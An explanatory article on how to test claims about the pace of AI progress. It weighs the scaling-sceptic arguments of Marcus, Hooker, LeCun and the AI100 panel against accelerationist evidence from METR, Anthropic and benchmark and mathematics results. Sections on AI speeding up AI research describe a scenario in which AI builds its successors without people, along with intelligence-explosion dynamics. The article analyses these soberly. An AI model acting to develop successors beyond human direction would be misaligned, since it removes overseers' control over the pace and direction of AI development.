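# How to test claims that AI progress is slowing, steady or speeding up

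## What a claim about the pace of AI progress says

Claims about the pace of AI progress concern how quickly AI systems are gaining ability, and whether that speed is falling, steady or rising. People have argued about this in public since at least 2022, mostly about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The answer matters for both investment and policy. Investors have paid for ever larger computing clusters because they expect bigger systems to be better, and American export controls on AI chips rest on much the same expectation, as TIME pointed out in November 2024.

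In November 2026, two groups of experts published what sounded like opposite conclusions about the pace of AI progress within a week of each other. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR estimated that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on "well specified tasks". Five days later, the expert panel of AI100, a Stanford University study that reports every five years, published its conclusions. The first one listed in Smith (2026), *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, is that scaling, the practice of building AI with ever more data and computing power,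 is running into limits on both.

These two findings can both be true, because one method of improving AI can yield smaller and smaller gains while results improve faster by other means. The AI100 panel was describing one such method, while METR was describing one company's results and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain them. In the same list, the panel also called the pace of the past five years unprecedented.

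### Level, rate and acceleration

Much of the confusion comes from mixing up three quantities. The level is how capable systems are at a given moment. The rate is how fast the level changes. Acceleration is the change in the rate, which is positive if progress is speeding up and negative if it is slowing. A car that brakes from 100 to 60 kilometres an hour is still moving forward, and the invented scores below likewise keep rising, but more slowly.

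| Year | Best score, out of 100 (level) | Gain on the year before (rate) | Change in the gain (acceleration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | | |
| 2 | 46 | 27 | |
| 3 | 64 | 18 | −9 |
| 4 | 76 | 12 | −6 |
| 5 | 84 | 8 | −4 |

The best system failed on 81 tasks in year 1, then on 54, 36, 24 and 16 in the next four years. In year 5, it is correct to say that AI is still improving, because the best score is the highest so far. It is also correct to say that progress is slowing, because each gain is smaller than the last. A slowdown claim, meaning a claim that AI progress has stopped or slowed or will do so by some date, can therefore be true of the rate and false of the level. Progress could also be called steady, because the number of failures falls by a third every year.

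The three quantities also differ in how hard they are to measure. A level takes one measurement, a rate takes two, and acceleration takes at least three. The possible error grows with each step. If each score in the table could be off by one point in either direction, a yearly gain could be off by two points and a change in the gain by four, which is the full size of the last entry.

METR's finding about Anthropic is a claim about acceleration, so it depends on a baseline. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the baseline as March 2024 to October 2025 and reports METR's warning that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If it was, later growth would look faster by comparison.

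### How developers make and use a frontier model

The dispute is mostly about frontier models, those among the most capable at the time of their release. Laboratories also have models they haven't released, and including these can change the conclusion. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the building of AI by AI), the blogger thezvi argues that Anthropic's public models alone could support the view that progress jumped once and otherwise kept the same rate, but that this view doesn't hold up once the internal models are included.

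Developers begin with pretraining, the first and usually largest stage. They feed huge amounts of text and other data into a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and gradually adjust those numbers so that the network gets better at predicting what comes next. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to make a model, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). In 2017, TIME recounts, researchers at the Chinese company Baidu showed that more data and compute brought mathematically predictable improvements, whether a system dealt with images, speech or language. OpenAI named such regularities "scaling laws" in 2020. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, told TIME that GPT-4 took about 100 times the compute of GPT-3.

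After pretraining, developers train the model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer that scored well. The grader may be a person, another model, or a program that checks a sum or runs code. Developers first used this stage largely to make chatbots helpful and polite, and later to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, is the early example cited most often in this dispute.

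Reasoning models drew attention to a second kind of compute, inference compute, which is the operations a model uses each time it answers a question. Working longer uses more compute and often gives better answers. Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?*, a newsletter article from November 2024, relays an example from Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI. Giving a poker program 20 seconds to work on a hand improved it as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer would have. The article also cautions that the chart OpenAI published with o1 shows compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis and score on a linear vertical one, so the straight line means that each equal step in the score multiplies the compute needed.

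Researchers use benchmarks to find out whether any of this worked. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred mathematics problems with known answers. Because the tasks stay the same, people can compare a model from this year with one from three years ago. But a fixed set of tasks also has a maximum score, so once the best models get nearly everything right, score gains have to shrink, however much the models improve. Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, *Inside the AI Index* (2026), describes capabilities as advancing quickly and the ability to measure them as lagging behind.

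### Five claims behind "AI has hit a wall"

The phrase goes back to Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the scaling approach. People now use it for at least five different claims:

1. Pretraining yields less improvement per unit of compute than it used to.
2. Frontier models have stopped improving.
3. Frontier models improve only on tasks whose answers are easy to check.
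4. The models improve, but the gains do not reach the people and firms that use them.
5. The present method will never reach human-level ability.

The debate of late 2024 began with news about pretraining. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and once among the strongest believers in scaling, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's unreleased model Orion had improved on its predecessors by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and might not beat them at coding. Obsolete reviewed this coverage and concluded that returns to scaling up pretraining were levelling off, which is a narrower claim than "deep learning is hitting a wall".

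Scaling laws predict a falling return per FLOP, because each further gain requires multiplying the compute already used. The narrow version of the claim therefore counts against scaling only if models fall short of what the law predicted. Marcus made the claim in that form to TIME in 2024, while Anthropic told the magazine that it had seen no deviation from scaling laws. Sutskever and Anthropic both had an interest in the answer. Sutskever's new company had less money and computing power than its rivals, and Anthropic's future depended on more powerful models.

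Frontier models could keep improving even if pretraining had levelled off, because developers have other ways to improve them. People inside OpenAI reportedly called o1-preview "GPT-4o with reasoning", which suggests that the underlying model was not much larger, yet it beat GPT-4o on several benchmarks (and lost to it on others). During 2024, Anthropic's mid-sized model, Sonnet, overtook the company's largest, Opus. Showing that the frontier has stopped would require flat results from every route at once, over a long period. GPT-4 came 33 months after GPT-3, as Sevilla pointed out to TIME, so a few quiet months are weak evidence that progress has stopped.

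Claim 3 is incompatible with claim 2, since it grants that models improve at some tasks. Reinforcement learning would produce this pattern because it needs a score, which is easy to generate when a program can check a proof or run the code. It is much harder to judge automatically whether a business plan is sound or an essay is worth reading. METR accepts that this concern applies to its own work. Infobae reports its caveat that the index behind the Anthropic estimate measures easily verified tasks and could exaggerate the real improvement. Benchmarks need a scoring rule too, and most consist of tasks on which both sides expect gains, so another record score does little to refute the claim.

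Some evidence suggests that advances in AI are bringing little benefit to ordinary users or the economy. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) cites a report that OpenAI was finding its improvements hardly mattered to the average ChatGPT user. It attributes this to the questions such users ask, since a model that can already suggest a film has little room to do it better. The advances of 2025 showed up in coding agents, which most people never use. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, quotes the AI100 panel's verdict that "AI is not yet paying its way" and its finding that the economic impact does not show in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns. Both shortfalls are compatible with rapid progress in the models. They are evidence against it only if the benefits fail to arrive because the models cannot do the work, rather than because users don't need more capable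 models or firms have not yet reorganised around them.

The claim that the present method will never reach human-level ability has no bearing on pace, because progress could speed up every year without leading there. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Marcus described his 2022 essay as an argument about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with the full range of human intellectual ability. Rising benchmark scores don't refute that argument. But in November 2024 he also told TIME that the field had finally "hit a wall" and seemed to be stuck. That is a claim about pace, and a year or two of results can contradict it. Critics who count his failed predictions and defenders who say he was right all along are often talking about different claims.

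### Slowdown claims since 2022

Capabilities kept rising after each of the first three episodes below. That record should make people slower to believe the next claim that progress has hit a wall, but it doesn't refute the specific reports. The November 2024 reports, for instance, may have been right about pretraining even though better models followed. Two entries describe what came next using METR's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans.

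- March 2022: Marcus published the essay that gave the phrase its currency, Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022). OpenAI released GPT-4 a year later, and Marcus has since granted that "we did get some more progress".
- November 2024: The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported diminishing returns at the leading laboratories, to which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that "there is no wall". Over the following year, by Transformer's account, the best time horizon at 50% success rose from 41 minutes, for o1, to 2 hours 53 minutes, for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.
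- August 2025: OpenAI's release of GPT-5 disappointed many users and revived the talk of a slowdown. Within months, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* records, an Anthropic model reached a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success, though at 80% success it managed only 27 minutes, about the same as older models.
- November 2026: the AI100 panel wrote that scaling was running into constraints on data and compute, and it expects the frontier to move towards reasoning and inference compute. It is too early to say what came next.

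## The case that progress has slowed or soon will

People who think AI progress has slowed, or soon will, make four main arguments: scaling yields less and less improvement, language models lack something intelligence requires, further progress depends on breakthroughs nobody can schedule, and high test scores don't turn into useful work. These arguments don't depend on one another. For example, someone can think scaling has become a poor investment and still expect rapid progress from better algorithms.

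### Diminishing returns

In November 2026, the AI100 panel, twelve experts chaired by Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford, argued that scaling is nearing its limits, although it credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, the panel finds that new, high-quality data is running short and that compute for frontier models costs too much. It expects developers to turn to smarter algorithms and smaller models, and to give models more time to reason.

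Developers can run out of money to keep scaling even if scaling works exactly as expected. Suppose, with invented figures, that each equal step in ability takes ten times as much compute as the one before. If one step cost $1 billion, the next would cost $10 billion and the one after that $100 billion.

The headline on Constantin's article is stronger than the panel's text. Smith quotes the panel as writing that "the scaling paradigm is running into data and compute constraints". The panel's takeaways give no date for a slowdown, and the last is that if the current pace continues, the next five years should surprise people as much as the past five did. The panel therefore supports claim 1 in the list above, that pretraining yields less per unit of compute than it used to, but not claim 2, that frontier models have stopped improving.

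Marcus had warned of both shortages years earlier. In a post on the limits of scaling, he cited an estimate from a manuscript he was contributing to about BIG-bench, a large benchmark of the time. Mastering the benchmark by scaling, according to the estimate, would take just over a quarter of the electricity the United States used in 2022. He also suspected that scale would not improve performance at all on some tasks, such as working out what a speaker implies without saying it.

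Sara Hooker reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. She used to head Cohere Labs and was a research scientist at Google DeepMind, according to MBI Deep Dives' *Scaling Law Skepticism*. Its author had hardly come across any committed sceptics of scaling laws before reading her. She also sat on the AI100 panel, so her essay and the panel's report are not independent opinions. Hooker (2024) had already asked whether bigger is always better, in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She was writing about rules that apply to a model once its training compute passes a set amount. Such rules make sense only if compute is a good guide to what the model can do.

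Hooker, in *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing quickly. The largest models often don't perform best. Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network), outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. Dubach, in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, reports that Hooker also found a systematic trend when she plotted two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models.

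Hooker's case also rests on the limits of scaling laws. They reliably predict pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but one lesson Dubach takes from her essay is that they don't reliably predict performance on the tasks people want done. A developer that multiplies its training compute by ten can therefore predict the loss fairly well, but can predict what the new model will be able to do much less accurately. Dubach, who tracks AI spending for his own portfolio, thought Hooker was either early to a major insight or about to be wrong in public, since the largest data-centre companies were committing another $500 billion to AI chips and the buildings that house them.

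Training compute depends on how long a model trains as well as on its size, so parameter counts are an imperfect measure of it. The newsletter AI Snake Oil pointed out that models had been getting smaller but training for longer. Hooker's examples also show another kind of rapid progress, because Llama-3 outperforms a model more than 22 times its size. They support claim 1 and, if anything, count against claim 2. Someone persuaded by her should expect spending on compute to gradually become a worse guide to which models are best, as the word "slow" in her title suggests.

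### Missing ingredients

Marcus, LeCun and Sutskever all think that AI needs something more than larger versions of today's models, though they differ on what it is. Marcus focuses on reliability and understanding. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) argues against the idea that simply adding more data and GPUs, the chips that train AI models, would lead to AGI. OpenAI's 2020 scaling-law paper measured how well models predict words, which he says is not the same as comprehension. He adds that scaling laws are observations and could stop holding. Moore's law, a trend in computer chip production, held for decades and then, in his view, arguably began to slow.

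Marcus's evidence is that the same faults remain after each increase in compute. Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, used 15 times the compute of Grok 2. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported that it still occasionally made mistakes in basic maths and spelling. When Marcus tried Grok 3, it generated an account of a sizeable earthquake in Billings, Montana, that had never happened, and it couldn't label the basic parts of a bicycle.

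Marcus did expect reasoning models to bring gains for a while, at least on some kinds of problem. He noted that their developers all showed off results in mathematics and coding, where they can generate huge amounts of verified training data, and he doubted that the method would work as well on open-ended problems. AI Snake Oil predicted that self-play, in which a system produces its own training data by competing against itself, would work only in exceptional cases. Go is one, because the game is self-contained, and writing code may be another. Both points support claim 3, that models improve only where answers are easy to check.

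LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, blames the design of large language models (LLMs). "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs," he said before he left. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* explains the reasoning behind this view. A language model learns from text that people have already written, without ever acting in the world and seeing what happens, and its parameters stay fixed once training ends.

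LeCun's alternative is JEPA, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture. A JEPA model compresses what it observes into a more abstract form that leaves out unnecessary detail, then makes its predictions at that level instead of predicting every word or pixel. LeCun and his colleagues want to pair it with another system that takes actions and learns from their consequences. Meta has built an early version, V-JEPA 2, and a robot using it learned to move particular objects on command without having seen them before. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, is pursuing the broader plan.

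People also learn from far less experience than machines do. A writer for Transformer got a driving licence in Florida after 50 supervised hours. Waymo's self-driving system, which is not a language model, has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, yet it can still drive in circles for no clear reason. If human brains have a way of learning that current systems lack, more text and chips may not supply it.

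Sutskever's version is the least specific of the three. He calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He says that because the scale is now so big, "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers". In that remark, he doesn't say which discovery is missing or claim that models will stop improving while people look for it.

All three mainly support claim 5, that the present method will never reach human-level ability, and none of them says in the remarks above when progress will slow. Marcus came closest when he called AGI increasingly unlikely "at least in the near term". He has also made bets with fixed deadlines. Rising benchmark scores don't refute this argument, just as they don't refute Marcus's 2022 essay.

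### Dependence on breakthroughs

Progress from a single technique often follows an S-curve. Gains are small while people learn to use the technique, then large, then small again as they exhaust what it can do. Ge, Bastani and Bastani have fitted an S-curve, or sigmoid, to data on AI capabilities. On this view, the steady progress of the past decade is a chain of S-curves, and it stays steady only if each new technique arrives before gains from the previous one run out.

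The timing of new techniques greatly affects whether progress appears to slow. Suppose a technique adds 5, 10, 20, 20, 10 and 5 points in six successive years and then nothing. If an equally good successor starts in year 4, the combined gain stays between 20 and 25 points a year from year 3 to year 7, and an observer would see no slowdown. If the same successor starts in year 7 instead, the yearly gain falls to 5 points and stays there for two years.

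Nobody can guarantee that date, and AI has had one very long wait before. Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, an ancestor of today's neural networks, in the late 1950s. By 1971, according to Transformer, most of the field had turned to hand-written rules. Neural networks eventually became the dominant approach, but they didn't show what they could do at scale until 2012, with AlexNet, an image-recognition system that Sutskever worked on.

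Heads of AI companies have said things that fit this argument. In late 2024, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that scaling laws were not physical laws and that some scepticism about them was healthy, and he pointed to inference compute as the next thing to scale. Altman has since said "I bet there is another new architecture to find", one that would improve on transformers (the network design behind nearly all current language models) as much as transformers improved on LSTMs, the older design they replaced. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, takes the remark as a retreat, because Altman had claimed fourteen months earlier to know how to build AGI and now didn't claim to have found the new architecture, though he was betting that it exists.

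If the argument is right, progress will slow when gains from reasoning models run out, unless something else is ready by then. Claim 2 would then be true for a time, but the argument alone isn't enough to predict when. The argument is also compatible with progress speeding up again afterwards, which distinguishes it from LeCun's view that language models are the wrong approach to reaching human-level ability.

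### A gap between scores and use

Marcus's economic argument also starts from this unreliability. Reasoning models cost more to run, so customers pay more and still find errors, and he expected them to be disappointed. One customer had copied him on a several-page refund demand. He also cited Klarna, a payments company that committed fully to AI, apparently because it expected scaling to make things work, and then reversed course. AI companies all know roughly the same methods, so they compete on price. Marcus concluded in February 2025 that many would probably never earn back their investments, and told readers to expect "a major correction, possibly soon".

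The AI100 panel's verdict that AI is not yet paying its way also supports claim 4, that the gains don't reach the people and firms that use the models. This lack of benefit could also slow progress in the models themselves. Developers pay for compute largely with investors' money, and investors who see no return may stop providing it. The sums at risk are large. The panel found that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, accounted for more than 15% of American stock market gains in 2025.

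Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues that the tests create part of the gap, because their tasks are clear-cut and real work is messier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He finds that the length of real tasks AI could handle at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than forecasters had projected. The forecasts he used were *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, and extrapolations of METR's time horizon.

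Naam's argument can be tested sooner than any other in this section. He says influential forecasts predict that by 2027 AI will complete, without help, tasks that would take a person years, and he thinks data from inside the companies contradicts them. If he is right, AI won't be doing such work by then. But progress can be slower than forecast without slowing down. Naam calls current abilities impressive, and his evidence would fit steady progress at a lower rate than forecasters expected.

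### What the sceptics have conceded or revised

Marcus now puts more weight on the claim that scaling will not lead to AGI than on the claim that it will hit a wall. In early 2026 he described the AGI claim as the constant theme of his newsletter. He also counts Sutskever, LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among those who no longer believe in pure scaling. Some of his other examples are weaker. He cites Musk's admission that xAI was "not built right" and Mark Zuckerberg's delay of a Meta model, but either problem could have causes other than scaling.

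LeCun has changed his mind less than his place on that list suggests. In 2022 he publicly mocked Marcus's claim that AI was hitting a wall, but he had already spent decades promoting other designs.

Sutskever thought the change was real but came before 2025. *Is AI progress slowing down?* quotes him telling Reuters in 2024 that "we're back in the age of wonder and discovery once again". At the time he placed the age of scaling in the 2010s, but he later moved it to 2020 to 2025. His periods are therefore better read as describing what researchers are working on than as measuring how fast models improve.

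The AI100 panel concedes that few people predicted, even five years ago, where AI would be today. Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), which announces a talk by Wooldridge, lists among the topics why the field's insiders underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go.

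## The case that progress is steady or accelerating

Some people who reject slowdown claims think AI is improving quickly and at a roughly constant rate. Others think the rate itself keeps rising, because AI now does part of the research that produces better AI. A constant rate would show that progress hasn't slowed, but not that AI has started to speed up its own development.

### Fast progress at a constant rate

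People who think progress is steady agree with sceptics that any one technique eventually yields less, but they point out that a new one has so far arrived in time, as reasoning models did in 2024 when people began to doubt pretraining. Developers also keep adding compute, data and researchers, which can offset falling returns. Even if each equal step in ability takes ten times the compute of the last, a developer whose compute grows tenfold every year gains one step a year for as long as it can fund that growth.

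The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score per model that Epoch AI estimates from results on many benchmarks. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before 2024. Since then it has risen at a nearly constant rate of roughly 14 to 15 points a year.

Naam (2026) gives the most detailed defence of this view in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, an essay from September. He expects "incredibly rapid AI progress by the standards of nearly any other technology" but sees no sign that progress is speeding up. He estimates that the feedback from better AI to better AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

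In a simplified version of the loop, suppose an improvement of 10 points helps researchers find further improvements. If the loop has a fifth of the strength needed to sustain itself, the 10 points lead to 2 more, those 2 lead to 0.4 more, and the total settles at 12.5. At full strength, each gain would lead to another at least as large, with no extra chips or staff.

Part of Naam's evidence is OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. Without human help, OpenAI's models completed only 86% of the tasks that would have taken a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, their success rate was 80% on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes, and that task length in July was close to the average. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had the same success rate on METR's coding tasks at a length of about three hours. Naam admits that the two sets of tasks differ, which makes the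 gap hard to interpret. The lack of improvement by July is stronger evidence, though staff who trust the models more may be giving them harder tasks of the same length.

Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* reports that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens per researcher (tokens are the chunks of text a model reads and writes) but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If output grows as a power of input, those figures imply an exponent of about 0.1, at which doubling the output takes 1,024 times the input. But the number of experiments is a crude measure of output. It doesn't reflect whether the experiments got better, and a shortage of chips could hold it down however good the AI was.

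Adding more AI researchers may not help much either. In a 2026 model of self-improvement, Alan Chan and colleagues assume that doubling the effective research workforce makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. In the experiments Naam reviews, large teams of AI agents do far worse than that on hard problems, with each doubling of the team adding the same fixed gain or less. He concedes that there are few such experiments.

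People can accept that AI progress is accelerating and still doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress takes more research spending than the last. On their estimates, ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

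### AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, is the fullest statement of the accelerating view from a laboratory. It first cites task length, which it says has been doubling every four months, faster than the earlier trend of every seven. Its own examples illustrate this acceleration poorly, because they show slower growth in the second year than in the first. The Claude models it lists handled tasks of about 4 minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that, a rise of more than twentyfold followed by one of eightfold.

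The change in doubling time from seven months to four also conflicts less with the steady view than it seems to. Naam cites a rule of thumb from Epoch that five ECI points correspond to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. By that rule, the horizon doubles every four months at 15 points a year and every seven and a half months at 8 points a year. Both camps are therefore largely describing the same 2024 speed-up.

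AI is unlikely to have caused that speed-up. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code before February 2025, and more than 80% by May 2026. If using AI to do AI research raises the rate of progress, the effect should appear as a second, later speed-up.

Anthropic's case that a second bend is coming rests mostly on internal tests. In one, Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. People had fixed the goal and the measure of success in advance, so the test shows skill at carrying out research but provides little evidence of skill at choosing what to research.

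Another test comes closer to measuring judgement. Anthropic selected 129 moments at which a researcher had gone down a wrong path, then asked Claude models what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared their suggestions with the researcher's own move. It preferred the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. The selection favoured the models, whose suggestions were preferred only about 20% of the time when the researcher's move was already strong.

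Anthropic argues that progress would compound even if Claude never learned to choose good problems, because each researcher could direct far more work. It also notes that Amdahl's law limits this effect, since the parts of a process that haven't sped up cap the pace of the whole. If AI made 90% of the work ten times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole process would be only about five times faster. Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

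The company describes three possible futures: the trend stalls, AI does most of the work while people keep setting the direction, or AI builds its successors by itself. It thinks the evidence points to the second. It calls the first unlikely because every capability it can measure has followed the same curve, and it has "not yet seen that curve bend".

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that self-improvement was starting across the industry and calling for companies to coordinate on the pace. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reported in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, had moved its timelines earlier after METR's November report on Anthropic. He thought such revisions were in the right direction and many were months overdue, though he worried that some people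 were overreacting.

A loop that keeps speeding up need not produce a sudden explosion in capability. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that the outcome depends heavily on how long each trip around the loop takes. Suppose each generation of AI is twice as capable as the last and takes half as long to build, so that the build times are 12 months, 6, 3 and so on. These times add up to 24 months, so in theory capability becomes infinite by then. If the build times fall more slowly, as 12, 6, 4, 3 and so on (12 divided by the number of the generation), progress still accelerates forever, but capability never becomes infinite.

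Most people who can see this evidence firsthand have a financial stake in it. Anthropic sells Claude and needs investors to pay for chips. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* asked whether the June report was partly marketing, and pointed out that faster development requires more compute. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that Anthropic disclosed in a November filing, shortly before its shares went on sale, that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Hyperdimensional's author works at OpenAI, a competitor, though he writes in a personal capacity. OpenAI has the same incentive to sound impressive, which makes its 15-minute figure more believable.

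### Hard benchmarks and open problems in mathematics

Both camps point to how quickly models' scores have risen on tests designed to be hard for them. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. The best score rose from about 3% in May 2025 to 95% in September 2026, although the later figure comes from the model's developer. Scores on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of research-level mathematics problems, rose from about 5% to 97.6% in 14 months. Epoch corrected the problem set during that time, so the two scores don't cover exactly the same problems.

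These results are very hard to reconcile with claim 2, that frontier models have stopped improving, but they are much less useful for distinguishing a steady rate of improvement from a rising one. If ability had grown at a constant rate, with the odds of solving a Tier 4 problem multiplying by the same factor every month, the scores at equal intervals over the 14 months would have been 5%, 22%, 59%, 89% and 97.6%. The score would have risen sharply in the middle of the period and levelled off towards the end, even though ability grew at the same rate throughout.

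Open problems don't have a maximum score in the same way, and in autumn 2026 AI systems began to solve famous ones. In September, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid motion can break down, in 88 hours. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, this was a version in which an outside force acts on the fluid.

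The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an unreleased Claude model had failed to prove the hypothesis but had raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey it from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof he had found with Claude. He had set the direction, but wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end.

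Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. Code that passes this check could still state a different theorem from the Riemann hypothesis or assume something it needed to prove. Andrew Sutherland of MIT looked for both problems, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. He compiled all 175,187 files, ran the proof through several independent checkers, and found that it proves the hypothesis as Lean's mathematical library defines it, using only Lean's three standard axioms. The non-profit that develops Lean declared "full confidence" in the result, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

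So the proof is very probably correct, but nobody yet understood it in the days after its release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, relays that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the Clay Mathematics Institute will award its $1 million prize only after publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. The announcement came the day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, which raised about $81 billion according to Clubic's *Claude aide un chercheur à proposer une preuve de l’hypothèse de Riemann*. Alpöge called the timing horrible and rejected a cynical reading of it. Outsiders could run the checks themselves, so his employer's interest gives little reason to doubt the proof.

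The main disagreement is over what these proofs imply for AI research. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* that many in the industry think a system able to prove the Riemann hypothesis could probably also make large improvements to AI models. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics because both reward persistence and have answers that a machine can check. Naam had already granted that AI would become superhuman in formal mathematics, but doesn't think this carries over to everything else. AI research can be slower to check than mathematics, which favours Naam's view. Independent checkers got through Alpöge's proof in minutes, while a new way of training a large model may need an expensive run before anyone knows whether it works.

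### What would count against each view

If the steady view is right, the best ECI score will gain another 14 or 15 points over the next year, and METR's time horizon will grow roughly eightfold. If the accelerating view is right, both gains will be larger than that, and larger still the year after. If a company's supply of compute stopped growing, progress should slow on the steady view, but on the accelerating view a strong enough feedback loop would keep it going through better software alone.

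Naam would have to revise his view if the rate of progress rose without a matching rise in compute and staff, or if the research tasks OpenAI's models can finish alone went from taking minutes to taking days. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled is the first serious evidence of this kind, and it appeared after his September essay. It counts against his finding of no acceleration, but it doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. Hyperdimensional also notes other readers' objection that Anthropic's spending on compute appears to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

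It would count against the view that progress is accelerating if AI did a growing share of the research while the index kept rising at its old rate. Defenders of that view could reply that AI was making up for problems that kept getting harder, and Naam himself thinks better AI may be necessary just to maintain the pace. That reply would defend the claim that AI contributes to research, but not the claim that progress is speeding up.

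The AI Futures Project appears to give at least an even chance that AI able to do all AI research without people will arrive in 2027, since Mowshowitz disagrees with its forecast and puts the chance somewhat below 50%. He says he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to such AI existed by the end of 2028, unless development is deliberately slowed.

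## Turning a slogan into a hypothesis that can fail

Hypothesis-driven evaluation means starting from a claim and designing a test whose result would differ depending on whether the claim is true. People arguing about the pace of AI often start instead from whatever benchmark results are available, notice that some are flat or have risen sharply, and then explain why.

People who choose their evidence after seeing the results can find support for almost any claim. Suppose, with invented numbers, that progress is steady and that each of 20 benchmarks has a 10% chance of showing no gain over six months by luck. If the benchmarks vary independently, a critic who searches all 20 has an 88% chance of finding at least one that shows no gain. If the critic had named a single benchmark beforehand, that chance would have been only 10%, so a flat result would be much stronger evidence of a slowdown.

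### What a testable claim has to specify

"AI progress is slowing" leaves out almost everything a test would need. The table below fills in the missing parts for an example using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and invented thresholds.

| Part | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | What is slowing? | The best score on the ECI |
| Set of models | Whose progress counts? | Models available to the public |
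| Baseline period | Slower than when? | 2024 to 2026, at 14 to 15 points a year |
| Size of change | How much slower? | Half the old rate, or about 7 points a year |
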